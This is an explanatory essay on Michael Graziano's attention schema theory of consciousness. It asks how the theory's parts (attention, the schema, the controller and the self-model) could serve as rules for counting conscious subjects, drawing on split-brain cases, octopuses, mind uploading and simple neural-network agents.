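# Counting Subjects by Attention and Its Model: What Attention Schema Theory Implies

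## What does attention schema theory claim?

Attention schema theory is a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, first proposed it with Sabine Kastner in 2011 and has since developed it with members of his laboratory. Its central idea is that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, called the attention schema, and that people believe they are aware of things because of what this model contains. On this view, awareness is attention as the model describes it, with the underlying mechanisms left out, rather than something extra that brain activity gives off.

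Attention schema theory ties awareness to one particular mechanism, so it should have implications for how many subjects there are. A subject is something that has experiences or, in terms closer to the theory's own, something that takes itself to be aware. The implications depend on which parts of the theory are used to count subjects, and those parts are easy to confuse.

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, use "awareness", "consciousness" and "subjective experience" to mean the same thing. Experimenters can ask about it by asking whether a person believes they perceived a stimulus, which is different from asking whether the person can tell what the stimulus was. Patients with blindsight insist that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet their guesses about what is there can be right far more often than chance. The theory is about the awareness these patients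 have lost.

### Attention

The senses deliver far more information than a brain can process in depth, so signals compete. Graziano and Webb take their account of this competition from Robert Desimone and John Duncan's theory of "biased competition". The signals that win grow stronger, suppress other signals and gain more influence over memory, decisions and movement. The competition starts in the eye's circuitry and continues at every later stage. In this sense, a person attends to an apple when the brain's representation of the apple has won the competition.

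Bottom-up and top-down influences both affect the outcome of this competition. A flash or sudden movement can capture attention from the bottom up, whatever the person is doing. The boost is brief, and a short period of inhibition follows it. The controller is the process that sends top-down signals, which are based on current goals. These signals strengthen what matters to the task, weaken what does not, and can hold attention in place for much longer. Many psychologists use "attention" only for top-down control, but Graziano and Webb use it for the whole competition, including bottom-up capture. They also grant that some effects don't fit neatly into either category, and the distinction they care about is whether an effect serves the task.

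Attending to something is different from looking at it. A person can stare at one object while attending to another at the edge of vision, and can attend to a sound, a memory or a thought. Attention also comes in degrees, with most of it on one thing and a little on several others.

### The schema and the apple

Suppose a person is attending to an apple. Their brain holds a visual representation detailed enough for them to report that the apple is red, round and within reach, but that representation contains no information about awareness. Graziano and Webb argue that for the person to report being *aware* of the apple, the brain also needs information about the self and about the relation between the self and the apple. They write the combined representation as S+A+V, where S is a model of the self as a physical and mental agent, A is a model of the attention that connects the self to the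 apple, and V is the visual representation of the apple. The plus signs show that separate representations are linked into a larger one. A is the attention schema, or "schema" for short.

The schema leaves out nearly everything a neuroscientist would include, such as neurons, competing signals, and the lateral inhibition by which active cells reduce their neighbours' activity. The brain does not need these details. The schema depicts attention only as something that takes hold of an item, more or less intensely, and makes it possible to act on it. A person who had only this sketch would conclude that they could mentally possess things without any physical means of doing so. Graziano and Webb compare this simplification to the way the brain represents colour. An apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the visual system reduces to red. White is a more striking case, because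 the visual system represents it as brightness without colour, and learning that white light contains every colour does not change how it looks.

The attention schema describes attention itself. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, calls it a misconception that the schema lists the things a person is attending to. When a person attends to an apple, information about the apple belongs to the visual model of the apple. The schema represents whether something captured the person's attention or the person directed it, how wide and intense it is, how fast it moves, whether a distraction is drawing some of it away, and how attention will probably affect memory and action. Graziano (2022), in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, stresses that this description changes from moment to moment and that nobody chooses to construct it. If attention leaves the apple entirely,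 the component that represents attention to the apple disappears, and the visual representation fades because attention is no longer boosting it. Both return when attention returns to the apple.

Real attention is a mix of visual and auditory, spatial and feature-based, and overt and covert processes. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) ask why the brain would build one schema for all of them rather than several. They answer that behaviour depends mostly on what has won the overall competition at a given moment, so it is efficient for the brain to model attention as "a single, diffuse thing". This is an argument about what would be useful, and nobody has tested it by counting the schemas in a brain.

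The schema supplies only the feature shared by everything people call consciousness, that there seems to be an experience at all. It has nothing to do with what makes pain different from the sight of red, or with how people decide and remember. Graziano compares it to the spark plugs in an engine.

### From attention to speech

Graziano explains how attention leads to the words "I am aware" by starting with an arm. The brain has a model of the real arm. Higher cognition, which includes working memory, has access to some of what is in the model, and the machinery of speech can put some of that into words. A person with closed eyes can therefore say, correctly, "my arm is up in the air". Each step loses detail. The model lacks the muscle attachments and proteins of the real arm, thought receives only part of the model, and speech conveys less again. Graziano distinguishes the four steps by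 saying that people *really* have an arm, *intuit* it (the automatic model), *think* they have it and *say* they have it.

By contrast, something can be in a person's head without the person knowing it is there. Blood flow in the brain is as real as an arm, but as far as anyone knows the brain has no model of it that is available to thought, so nobody can report on it by introspection.

Attention schema theory claims that the brain models its own attention, much as it models the arm. Attention is a competition among signals, and the attention schema is the brain's model of that competition. Higher cognition draws on the schema, and the person says "I am aware of the apple". The schema provides the information behind "am aware of", while other models provide the information behind "I" and "the apple". *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) presents the same sequence as Items 1 to 4.

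The 2024 paper sets three tests for what belongs at the start of the chain. The candidate must be a physical process that neurons can register, it must broadly resemble the awareness people describe, and it must come and go with that awareness. Attention passes the first test easily. For the second, Graziano and colleagues had already listed seven similarities between attention and awareness in 2019, including that both have a target, select a little from a great deal, come in degrees, and range over the same sights, sounds, thoughts and emotions. Support for the third comes from a large body of experiments, including those on inattentional blindness, in which people whose attention is elsewhere fail to notice things in plain view. Memory and decision-making do much worse on this third test, since a person can be fully aware while recalling nothing and deciding nothing.

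Attention and awareness do not always match. A faint or masked stimulus can draw attention while the person reports seeing nothing. Graziano counts this in the theory's favour because a model can fail to match the thing it models, as when an amputee still feels the missing limb. That seems right, and it is evidence against equating awareness with attention. But any further process that attention usually triggers would also correlate closely with attention, with a few exceptions. The correlation alone therefore cannot show that the further process is a *model*. To support that claim, the theory relies on the argument that every report must be based on information, and on the functions a model of attention could serve.

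Graziano and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of consciousness. *I-consciousness* (i for information) is what the brain physically has. In 2019 they described it using global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when attention boosts it enough to make it available across the brain. In 2020 Graziano simply equated i-consciousness with attention. *M-consciousness* (m for mysterious) is the ethereal inner experience that people believe they have. Graziano illustrates this with a house that has a painting of itself on the living-room wall, and an owner who has never noticed that the painting represents the house.

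Graziano sometimes uses "m-consciousness" for the model and sometimes for the essence that the model depicts. The model is a physical thing in the brain, while the essence does not exist in the form depicted, so anyone counting needs to know which one is meant. The term is most useful for what the model depicts, with "schema" kept for the model.

### What awareness is, and what the schema is for

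In attention schema theory, awareness is what the schema depicts. Graziano also claims that the schema's main function is to help control attention.

The second claim is based on an analogy with the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. A brain reaches for a cup better with a model of how forces move the arm than by trying out muscle forces and keeping those that work. But the model must have the arm in the right place at the start, or the hand misses. Control engineers hold that a controller generally works better with a model of the thing it controls. Graziano applies this principle to attention, which also moves and takes hold of things, though with many more degrees of freedom than a hand. The 2022 paper compares the uses of the two schemas. The body schema guides movement, helps a person read the postures of others, and gives people something to report about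 their own bodies. The attention schema is meant to guide attention, help a person judge what others are attending to, and supply beliefs about consciousness. To support the idea that it guides attention, Graziano cites experiments in which people steer their attention badly when they are unaware of what has drawn it.

Graziano says in the same paper that he originally intended the schema to explain how people and other primates control their attention so skilfully, not to explain consciousness. He later used the same model to explain awareness.

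Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, describe the theory as making two separate inferences. The first goes from the link between awareness and attentional control to an internal model that assists control. The second goes from that model to awareness itself, by proposing that the same information underlies people's judgements that they are aware. Thorat and Chopra argue that establishing the first does not establish the second, which needs its own evidence. This is correct, and the reverse also holds, though they do not say so. Showing that all talk of awareness draws on a model of attention would not show that the model helps control attention, since it might only inform speech or help people understand others.

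Other recent restatements blur the distinction or omit half of it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes the theory as holding that an attention schema generates consciousness, and defines the schema as a model of attention "with the function of controlling it". This definition includes the second claim in the first, so a model of attention with no role in control would not count as a schema. Graziano's definition is less strict. He would also resist the word "generates", since on his account nothing extra comes into being when a brain models its attention. A 2025 review, *Consciousness Research Through Pain*, wrongly reports the theory as saying that consciousness arises from attention, which leaves out the schema. On Graziano's account, a brain with attention but no schema could support a good description of an apple but would contain no information about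 being aware of it.

### Does it explain only why people say they are aware?

Many readers feel at this point that the theory explains something other than consciousness. Several philosophers and scientists, including David Rosenthal and Joseph LeDoux, raised this objection with Graziano in commentaries in 2020. They argued that experience is something people have, and that explaining why a brain produces the thought and the statement "I am conscious" does not yet explain being conscious.

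Graziano replies that even if the objectors are right that the brain produces a real inner feeling, a person's belief in that feeling must still rest on information in the brain, because nobody can believe or assert anything that the brain does not represent. That information is a model, and the brain's models always simplify. So the consciousness people describe differs from whatever consciousness they have. In Graziano's view, someone who insists "but I can feel it right now" is only consulting the model again.

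The 2024 paper makes this more precise with two arrows. Arrow A runs from neural activity to feeling and is the hard problem of consciousness. Arrow B runs from feeling back to neural activity, and Graziano thinks most theories leave it out. For a feeling to be the reason someone talks about feelings, it has to change what neurons do. The brain would then need something that responds to feeling as the eye's receptors respond to light, and no one has found such a thing.

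Arrow B is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks feeling is something beyond the activity of neurons. It is much less of one for a physicalist who says that feeling *is* a neural process, since neural processes affect other neurons all the time and need no special receptor. Graziano can still reply that reports pass through a simplifying model. But then he and the physicalist disagree about whether the process behind the model should be called "consciousness", and Graziano partly concedes that it should by using the term "i-consciousness".

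Thorat and Chopra, drawing on the philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer, raise a different objection. A model with missing details may explain why people describe awareness incompletely, but it does not obviously explain why awareness seems impossible to reduce to anything physical. The arm schema leaves out muscles and bone, yet hardly anyone concludes that arms are nonphysical. Graziano and Webb partly answer this by noting that attention has no edges, brightness or exact location for a model to depict, so a model of it will be vaguer than a model of an arm. Graziano and colleagues add that people cannot switch the model off, and that the brain tags it as real, just as it tags the sight of an apple as real rather than imagined. This explains fairly well why people are certain of their awareness, but less well why they are convinced that no mechanism could account for it.

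Whether to call the theory illusionist, meaning that consciousness is not what it seems, is partly a matter of taste. In 2020 Graziano preferred "caricature", because a caricature depicts a real person and serves a purpose. By 2024 he was describing the theory as overtly illusionist, though he still recommended "caricature". Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, introduce the theory through the body schema and class it as illusionist. They say its adherents can answer the objection by holding that the "phenomenal feel itself" is the illusion that the model creates. That is a fair summary as long as one remembers that attention is real, and that people who report awareness are misdescribing something real rather than inventing it.

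Graziano also infers that there is no good answer to where in the chain consciousness is. He considers attention, the schema, higher cognition and some interaction among them, but rejects the question as badly formed, like asking which part of a car contains its driving around.

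## Does the theory say how many subjects there are?

Graziano explains awareness one brain at a time and gives no rule for deciding whether there is one subject or two. His examples have one person, one apple and one brain that concludes it is aware. Graziano and Webb describe the linked models of self, attention and apple as "a single, larger, brain-spanning representation". Here "single" describes what a report requires, which leaves open what would follow if a brain built two such representations, or if two brains built one between them.

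Graziano and Kastner (2011), who introduced the theory in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, come a little closer to an answer. They propose that the machinery people use to perceive other people's minds also produces their own awareness. Damage to that machinery should therefore reduce awareness, and the nearest clinical match is hemispatial neglect, in which patients stop noticing anything on their left, usually after damage to the right hemisphere. To explain why patients lose only half of their awareness, Graziano and Kastner say that both hemispheres contain the machinery, with more of it on the right, so consciousness is "portioned in some unequal manner between the hemispheres". Two portions could mean two subjects or one subject whose machinery is spread across both hemispheres. Graziano and Kastner don't raise the question, and they write throughout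 as if each brain had one person in it.

A passage in Graziano's 2019 book, *Rethinking Consciousness*, which appears in Literary Hub's *The octopus an alien among us*, discusses how many agents an animal amounts to at a single moment. Graziano considers the lateral inhibition in a crab's eye the simplest form of attention. He imagines an animal with only this local kind, whose eyes and legs each pick out their own strongest signals. It would behave like "a collection of separate agents" glued together. An animal with centralised attention pools its signals in one competition and can make one coherent response. But Graziano is counting agents rather than subjects, and he counts them by how the animal behaves. He does not give any of these agents a model of its attention.

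The same excerpt describes the octopus, which has a central brain, a smaller processor in each arm and perhaps a separate schema for each arm. Graziano says nobody knows whether the octopus is subjectively aware. To illustrate the question, he imagines a device that plugs into the animal's head and turns the information there into speech. The device has one socket, so the thought experiment assumes one speaker.

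### Copies of a person

Graziano is much more explicit about number when he writes about mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and recreating it in a computer. In his *Guardian* essay *What happens if your mind lives for ever on the internet* (Graziano, 2019; reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2019), he calls the result a "new and equally valid version" of the person. In his story, the biological person leaves the clinic feeling cheated, while the simulated one wakes in a virtual apartment and phones home. Graziano compares the person's life to a letter Y. The stem is life before the scan, and the branches are the two lives after it, "each one equally and legitimately you". He calls the whole Y a "hyper you".

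Graziano says that both the biological person and the upload continue the life of the person who walked into the clinic, which is a claim about persons over time. Someone else might say that only the biological person continues that life and that the upload is a new person with copied memories. They would still agree that, on the day after the scan, there are two subjects (granting that the simulation is conscious at all), one eating ice cream at home and the other exploring a virtual New York. Each has its own attention, schema and means of control, so any rule based on those parts gives two, and the case can't help anyone choose between the rules.

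The number of persons and the number of subjects can also differ at a single time. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* describes two intuitions about split-brain patients, that each has two minds and that each is one person. Both could be right, so Graziano's willingness to call two branches "you" doesn't commit him to any view about how many subjects one brain can hold.

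One of Graziano's remarks raises the question of how many subjects exist at one time. Asked about uploading in McKenzie's interview, *Michael Graziano on The Evolution of Consciousness and Mind Uploading*, he said that after copying "there'd be two of you", and eventually perhaps millions, and that some uploads could have direct access to each other's thoughts. He expects this to bring "the breakdown of the concept of individuality". But he doesn't say whether two linked uploads are still two subjects, and the answer plausibly depends on the link. It might only carry messages, like a very fast conversation, and leave each upload's attention and schema unchanged. Or it might feed signals from both into one competition for attention, which two schemas would still describe. In the second case, the number of subjects would depend on whether we count competitions for attention or schemas.

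### What a counting rule has to do

Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, discuss how to test the claim that normal adults of some nonhuman species each contain more than one conscious subject. If this is even possible, counting animals is not a safe way to count subjects, and neither is counting brains, which is in effect what Graziano does. Gottlieb and Fischer look for a reliable proxy, something countable whose number matches the number of subjects, without trying to say what a subject fundamentally is. They consider two strategies, which both include a step that establishes consciousness and a step that separates one subject from another, but in different orders.

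The duplication strategy starts from the fact that people who have lost the use of a whole hemisphere are still conscious. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, Gottlieb and Fischer consider a split-brain patient minus the left hemisphere, and then the same patient minus the right. Each of these overlapping parts is an intrinsic duplicate of someone who has lost a hemisphere, so each is enough for conscious experience. This establishes two sites of consciousness but not yet two subjects, because the hemispheres might interact closely enough to belong to one subject.

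The next step is to ask whether the experiences at the two sites are unified, meaning that there is something it is like to have them together. On this strategy, the evidence is whether the patient has joint access to both contents, and so can use them together in speech, reasoning and deliberate action. Split-brain patients can report what appears on the right and draw what appears on the left, but not the other way round. The conclusion that the patient contains two subjects then depends on two contentious assumptions, that a lack of joint access shows a lack of unity and that one subject's experiences at a given time are always unified.

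The strategy's great advantage is that it needs no theory of consciousness. But it needs a duplicate that is already known to be conscious, and Gottlieb and Fischer point out that no such duplicate exists for an octopus's arm. Attention schema theory adds little here. Its account of attention might help explain why some contents are jointly available and others are not, but we would still need the duplicates to establish consciousness.

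The mind-first strategy starts by separating minds, whether or not they are conscious. It requires a view about which processes are mental, and then a relation *R* that holds between two mental states exactly when they belong to the same mind:

*M*₁ and *M*₂ belong to the same mind if and only if *R*(*M*₁, *M*₂).

Once *R* has sorted the states into minds, the investigator counts the minds and applies some criterion of consciousness to each.

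Gottlieb and Fischer examine two candidates for *R*. Sidney Carls-Diamante, a philosopher who has argued that octopuses may contain several minds, groups states by the independent cognitive system they belong to. Part of her evidence is that amputated arms can still make coordinated movements. Gottlieb and Fischer object that this evidence comes from severed arms, while the question is about the intact animal. Schechter proposes that states of one mind can affect each other directly, while separate minds affect each other only indirectly, through action and perception. The octopus looks more unified by that test, since Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed in 2011 that an octopus can use vision, which is available only to the central brain, to guide a single arm through a maze.

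A theory of consciousness enters at the last step. Gottlieb and Fischer consider global workspace theory and conclude that each arm would need its own workspace, and that belonging to an animal with one elsewhere would not be enough. They don't discuss attention schema theory, but the same requirement extends easily to it, since an arm would need its own attention schema to take itself to be aware. This is the most natural way to use the theory in counting, and it requires something else to settle the number of minds first.

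The theory could settle how many subjects there are only with a further argument. Gottlieb and Fischer criticise Carls-Diamante for using one fact, the arms' autonomy, to show both that minds are separate and that they are conscious. Anyone who counts subjects by counting schemas risks the same mistake in reverse, because having a schema may be what makes a system aware without each schema marking a separate subject. Gottlieb and Fischer point to the brain's visual and smell areas, which support different conscious states, though no one concludes that each area has its own subject.

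Asking people how many subjects they are doesn't help either, because someone who insists that there is only one of them is reporting what their self-model and schema depict. A brain could contain two schemas that each depict a single owner of awareness.

### Four candidate rules

Each part of attention schema theory suggests a different *R*. The four rules below are reconstructions. Graziano doesn't propose any of them, and the passages that support them were written to explain awareness, not to count anything.

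On the **attention rule**, two states belong to the same subject when they compete in the same attention process. Its best support comes from the 2020 paper, where Graziano calls i-consciousness, his term there for attention, "the real entity from which reports of m-consciousness derive". If attention is the consciousness people really have, it seems reasonable to count attention processes. But the rule has to specify one overall competition, or it would imply that there are subjects in the retina. It suits counting instances of i-consciousness, but it fits badly with counting things that take themselves to be aware, since attention alone doesn't make a brain take itself to be aware.

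Under the **schema rule**, two states belong to the same subject when the same schema describes the attention they receive. Its best support is Graziano's statement that people think and say they are aware "because the brain has an attention schema". But brains also model other people's attention. In Graziano and Kastner's example, Abel watches Bill look at a coffee cup, and Abel's brain represents Bill as aware of the cup, with the same machinery it uses for Abel's own awareness. If every model of attention counted, Abel's head would contain a subject for each person he was watching. The definition of a schema excludes these models, because a schema is a system's model of its *own* attention. However, "own" assumes that we already know where one system ends and another begins, which a counting rule was supposed to help determine.

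The **loop rule** gives one subject for each closed circuit of attention, schema and controller. Graziano and Webb predict that if awareness is a model that helps control attention, then attention without awareness should still be possible but harder to control. Graziano argued similarly in 2020 that animals need an effective controller to direct attention from within, and that an effective controller needs a model. On both accounts, the reason for having a schema is control. It would take a separate argument to show that control is also what makes a schema count as one subject's. The rule does at least give "own" a usable meaning. Abel's own attention is the attention that updates his schema and that his schema helps to steer. He can influence Bill's attention too, but only indirectly, for example by pointing at the cup.

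Finally, the **self-model rule** counts the models behind the "I" in "I am aware of X". Graziano and Kastner suggest that a brain distinguishes that "I" from other people by assigning awareness to a place, and that this spatial tag marks a set of mental states as one's own or someone else's, much as the brain assigns a colour to one object rather than another. The tag can be wrong. A patient had an out-of-body experience when Olaf Blanke and colleagues stimulated part of the patient's right hemisphere with an electrode, and people sometimes feel a stare from behind when nobody is there. The rule therefore has to count self-models rather than the places where a brain locates awareness, because someone with a misplaced self still has only one, and an imagined watcher is not a subject. The rule also needs a criterion for what makes a model a model of the *self*, which is the same problem the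 schema rule has with "own".

The table shows the number of subjects in each of five cases under each of the four rules. Each case has one attention process, one schema and one self-model unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Attention rule | Schema rule | Loop rule | Self-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two attention processes under one schema | 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
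| Two schemas of one attention process | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| A schema without control | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Control without a schema | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules give the same count for an ordinary human, which may be why Graziano has never needed to choose among them. This assumes that a human brain has only one overall attention process and one schema for it, and the argument for a single schema rests only on efficiency.

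The loop rule gives no definite answer in the second and third cases because the descriptions don't specify how the parts are connected. If two attention processes share a schema, one controller might steer both, or each might have its own. With separate controllers, the two circuits would overlap at the schema, and we would have to decide whether to count them as one loop or two. The answer is sometimes easier when one attention process has two schemas. If one schema guided attention and the other only supplied the words "I am aware", there would be one loop, although the schema rule would still give two subjects. Thorat and Chopra's distinction between the theory's two inferences is compatible with that arrangement.

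The self-model rule gives one subject in both of those cases only because one self-model is stipulated in the table. If each of two schemas came with its own "I", the rule would give two subjects. In the last case the system still has a self-model, but without a schema it has no information about awareness to attach to that model. Graziano would doubt that this case occurs in animals, and he guesses that most mammals and birds have some kind of schema.

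Counting subjects in whole numbers also leaves out differences of degree. In the interview with McKenzie, Graziano says that awareness varies by degree across species and that almost every animal has something like it or a simple precursor. Anyone applying the schema rule or the loop rule to an insect would have to decide how crude a model of attention can be and still count as a model.

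## How could a rule that counts control loops be derived?

Graziano never argues for the loop rule, but one can build most of an argument for it from his claims. The argument needs four premises.

1. Awareness is what an attention schema depicts.
2. A representation is an attention schema only if it tracks an attention process and serves the control of that process.
3. Two schemas are distinct only if they track and help control different attention processes.
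4. Each subject has exactly one such schema in use.

If all four hold, the number of subjects equals the number of schemas in use, which equals the number of attention processes that a schema helps to control. Counting these control loops therefore gives the number of subjects.

Only premise 1 is Graziano's own. He and his colleagues suggest a weaker version of premise 2, without the "only if". Premises 3 and 4 are additions to the theory, though the group's papers give each some support.

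### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 states the theory, so anyone who rejects the theory can reject the derivation. As Graziano (2017) stresses in *A Foundation for Engineering Artificial Consciousness*, the theory concerns only the claim to be aware. The derivation therefore counts things that take themselves to be aware. Someone who thinks experience is something beyond that claim would need another premise linking the two.

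Premise 2 is easier to dispute. The tracking requirement is hard to object to, since a model that bore no relation to attention would be a model of something else. The control requirement is more open to question because, as Graziano and Webb warn, a model of attention "might have more than one purpose". For example, a dieter who understands that people eat what they attend to will avoid standing near the dessert tray. The dieter is using the model to predict behaviour, and a brain could in principle make such predictions without steering attention at all.

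Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested whether a model of attention helps with control in practice. They trained a small neural network to play catch, in which a ball falls down a ten-by-ten grid and the agent moves a paddle to meet it. Random noise fills the grid except inside a three-by-three window, which is the agent's attention, and the agent has to keep this window on the ball. The schema is a second grid that shows where the window is and nothing about the ball. The agent gained half a point for each step with the ball in the window and lost half a point otherwise, so a perfect game of ten steps earned 5. Agents with a schema scored about 3.5. Agents that trained without one scored about 0.4, which means they kept the ball in the window only slightly more than half the time.

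That result was not inevitable, because the noise-free patch in the first grid already revealed the window's position. Wilterson and Graziano also grant that a larger network, or more training, might have succeeded without the schema. Their experiment supports the claim that a model of attention can serve control well, but it can't show that every model of attention serves control.

A follow-up experiment gives some reason to doubt that stronger claim. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, replaced the hard-wired schema with a black square that the agent could move independently of its attention. The agent learned to move the square so that its position carried some information about where the window was. It then scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking the ball, about the same as an agent with an exact copy of the window's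 position. When the researchers made the square move at random, the score fell to 0.93.

Piefke and colleagues then varied the noise. At the maximum, every pixel outside the window was black, so the agent could see where its own attention was. Moving the square at random now did little harm, but the square that the agent had learned to move still carried information about the window. They call the square an attention schema because they define a schema by the information in it. Under Premise 2, which is stricter, the same square is a borderline case at best. Whether the theory should be this strict is a question for later.

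"Serves" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the schema contributes to control now, or that evolution or training produced it for that purpose. On the second reading, an idle schema could still count as a schema, just as a stopped heart is still a heart. The loop rule needs the first reading, because a circuit is closed only while signals can go round it. Premise 4 therefore includes the words "in use".

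Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2, though it can seem to. Something is a key only if it fits a lock, but several keys can fit the same lock. Similarly, two models could both track and help control the same attention.

Graziano's tests for matching a model to the thing it models identify that thing, but they don't determine how many models of it a brain contains.

The best argument for premise 3 is that nothing else divides schemas up very well. Physical location doesn't, since Wilterson and Graziano think the body schema is probably spread across the somatosensory and motor areas, and they still call it one schema. The natural alternative is to divide schemas by what they track and control. This is a reasonable convention about the word "schema", not a discovery about brains. Conveniently, it means that two models of the same attention count as one schema if they feed the same controller,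 so a backup copy adds no subject.

Premise 4 has to be that each subject has exactly one schema in use and that each schema in use belongs to exactly one subject. The first half alone would allow two subjects to share a schema, or a schema to exist with no subject, so the number of schemas might not match the number of subjects. Graziano and Webb argue that a creature with an attention schema should conclude that it is aware, which rules out a working schema without a subject, but they don't consider whether two subjects could share one. The argument that one general schema is more efficient than many doesn't help either, because it concerns what a *brain* needs. Premise 4 is the weakest of the four, and there are reasons to doubt it even in a brain with a single loop.

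### The loop in three equations

Graziano and colleagues describe an imaginary machine made of three networks. Network A receives visual signals, which compete until some of them dominate. Network B predicts how A's attention will behave and uses feedback to help control it, so A and B form a control loop. Network C turns information from both into speech but is not part of the loop. A loop can therefore exist in an animal or a machine that cannot report anything.

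The description leaves out how B's predictions become commands. Three equations in discrete time steps can make this explicit. They are a reconstruction, and Graziano and his colleagues do not use them.

a(t+1) = f(a(t), s(t), u(t))

m(t+1) = g(m(t), u(t), e(t))

u(t) = h(m(t), goal)

Here *a* is the state of attention, *s* is the stimulus, *m* is the schema's estimate of attention, *e* is evidence about *a*, and *u* is the control signal. In the first equation, the next state of attention depends on its current state, the stimulus, and the control signal. In the second, the schema updates its previous estimate to account for the latest control signal, then corrects the result with any new evidence. In the third, the controller compares the schema's estimate with the goal and sets the next control signal. The controller has access to attention only through the schema.

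Attention affects the schema through the evidence, the schema affects the control signal, and the control signal affects attention, forming a loop.

Suppose someone is reading when a phone lights up nearby. Let *a* be the percentage of attention on the phone, with the rest on the book. The goal is zero. The simplest equations that do the job are these:

a(t+1) = a(t) + s(t) + u(t)

m(t+1) = m(t) + u(t) + ½(e(t) − m(t))

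u(t) = 0 − m(t)

The phone lights up once, at step 0, and adds 40 points. The evidence is accurate, so e(t) = a(t), but the schema corrects only half of its error at each step.

| Step | Attention on the phone, *a* | Schema's estimate, *m* | Control signal, *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

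At step 1, the phone has already captured 40% of the reader's attention, but the schema doesn't yet include this, so the controller does nothing. By step 2, some evidence has arrived and the schema puts the distraction at 20%, half the true figure, so the controller corrects by 20 points. From then on, the distraction halves at every step. Control works even though the schema is wrong from the moment the phone lights up, which fits Graziano's view that a schema needs to be useful rather than accurate.

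### Three ways to break it

The loop fails if the schema loses its evidence. In the example, the schema would then stay at 0, the controller would never act, and 40% of the reader's attention would remain on the phone. If the evidence disappeared just after step 2, the controller would make one push of 20 points, the schema would record the problem as solved, and the other 20 points would stay on the phone indefinitely. Graziano and Webb describe a similar problem with controlling the body. A person whose arm is numb and hidden from view can still move it, but has trouble holding it steady and may reach too far.

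They also describe two experiments on attention that look like this kind of failure. In a 1997 study by McCormick, a cue on one side of a screen meant the target would probably appear on the other side. Participants could move their attention away from the cue when they noticed it, but when they didn't, their attention stayed where the cue had been and they did worse. In 2006, Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe asked people to identify letters while dots moved at the edge of vision. Motion too faint to notice disrupted the task more than motion people could see.

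We would expect both results if the schema has no record of attention to unnoticed stimuli, but neither experiment measured a schema. The step from "unaware of the dots" to "the schema has no record of attention to the dots" assumes the theory, and Graziano and colleagues accept that other explanations may be possible.

The gap in these cases is also very local, since the participants' schemas presumably went on tracking attention to the letters and to the rest of the room. If any missing evidence opened the loop, a person would stop being a subject whenever they failed to notice a faint dot, which is absurd. So a loop has to count as closed as long as the schema gets enough evidence to track attention *in general*. The theory doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

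The loop also breaks when the controller ignores the schema. If the third equation becomes u(t) = h(goal), the controller has only the goal to work from, and we can suppose that it sends no corrections. The schema's estimate then climbs from 20 to 30 to 35, approaching the true figure of 40, while attention stays on the phone. A reader in this condition could correctly say, "I'm distracted by my phone", and remain distracted. The schema is accurate and available for speech, but it no longer contributes to control, so it fails premise 2. Whether it should still count is a separate dispute.

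Finally, there may be no schema. Without the second equation, a controller that gets no other information about attention cannot regulate it. But the controller could get the evidence directly. If u(t) = −½e(t), attention on the phone falls from 40 to 20 to 10 to 5, one step sooner than it did with the schema.

The worked example shows what a loop is, but it gives no reason to think that a brain needs a schema to have good control. Plain feedback is enough when the evidence is prompt and accurate. A model becomes valuable when the evidence is late, noisy or incomplete, and the results from Piefke and colleagues fit this. In their standard environment, where each pixel had an even chance of being black, a network could locate the window 60% of the time from the visual input alone, and 81% of the time when it was also given the square's position. The square made the most difference to the agent's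 score at this middling level of noise.

A controller with direct feedback still forms a circuit with attention. The loop rule counts zero subjects there only because it requires a schema somewhere in the circuit, and the border between evidence and a schema is not sharp. For example, a controller that averaged its last few readings would already hold a crude record of where attention had been. *Book review: Rethinking Consciousness* (2020) says more generally of Graziano's theory that there seems to be no clear line between things with an attention schema and things without one, especially across the whole range of possible computations.

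### Is every model-based controller a subject?

Engineers have built controllers with internal models for decades. Graziano says that a robot arm, the airflow in a building and a self-driving car are all easier to control with a model. Neuroscientists have proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, uses models to control movement. If a controller and a model in a closed loop were enough to make a subject, factories would be full of subjects and every human head would contain at least two, which most people would take as a refutation of the rule.

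The reply is that only models of *attention* count, a restriction already in premise 2. It isn't arbitrary. In the theory, a system takes itself to be aware because of what its model depicts, and a model can be useful for control without depicting awareness. A factory robot's model of its arm contains no information about awareness, and neither does the cerebellum's model, as long as it models movement.

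The reply works against those examples, but not against a machine that has a simple form of attention and a simple model of it. The agent that plays catch is such a machine. It has all the parts of a loop, and its network has only three layers of 200 artificial neurons. Wilterson and Graziano ask whether it is conscious and answer "yes and no". The agent has a simple version of some of the information that leads people to believe they are conscious, but it has none of the complex cognition and can't report anything.

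"Yes and no" is a fair answer to their question, but it doesn't give a count of subjects. Under the loop rule, this agent counts as one subject, just as a person does. A defender could accept that or require something more, such as a richer schema, a self-model or some way for thought to access the schema. But then the extra condition would determine what is a subject, and the loop would only help to tell subjects apart. That more modest role is easier to defend, and it fits the way Gottlieb and Fischer separate the two tasks.

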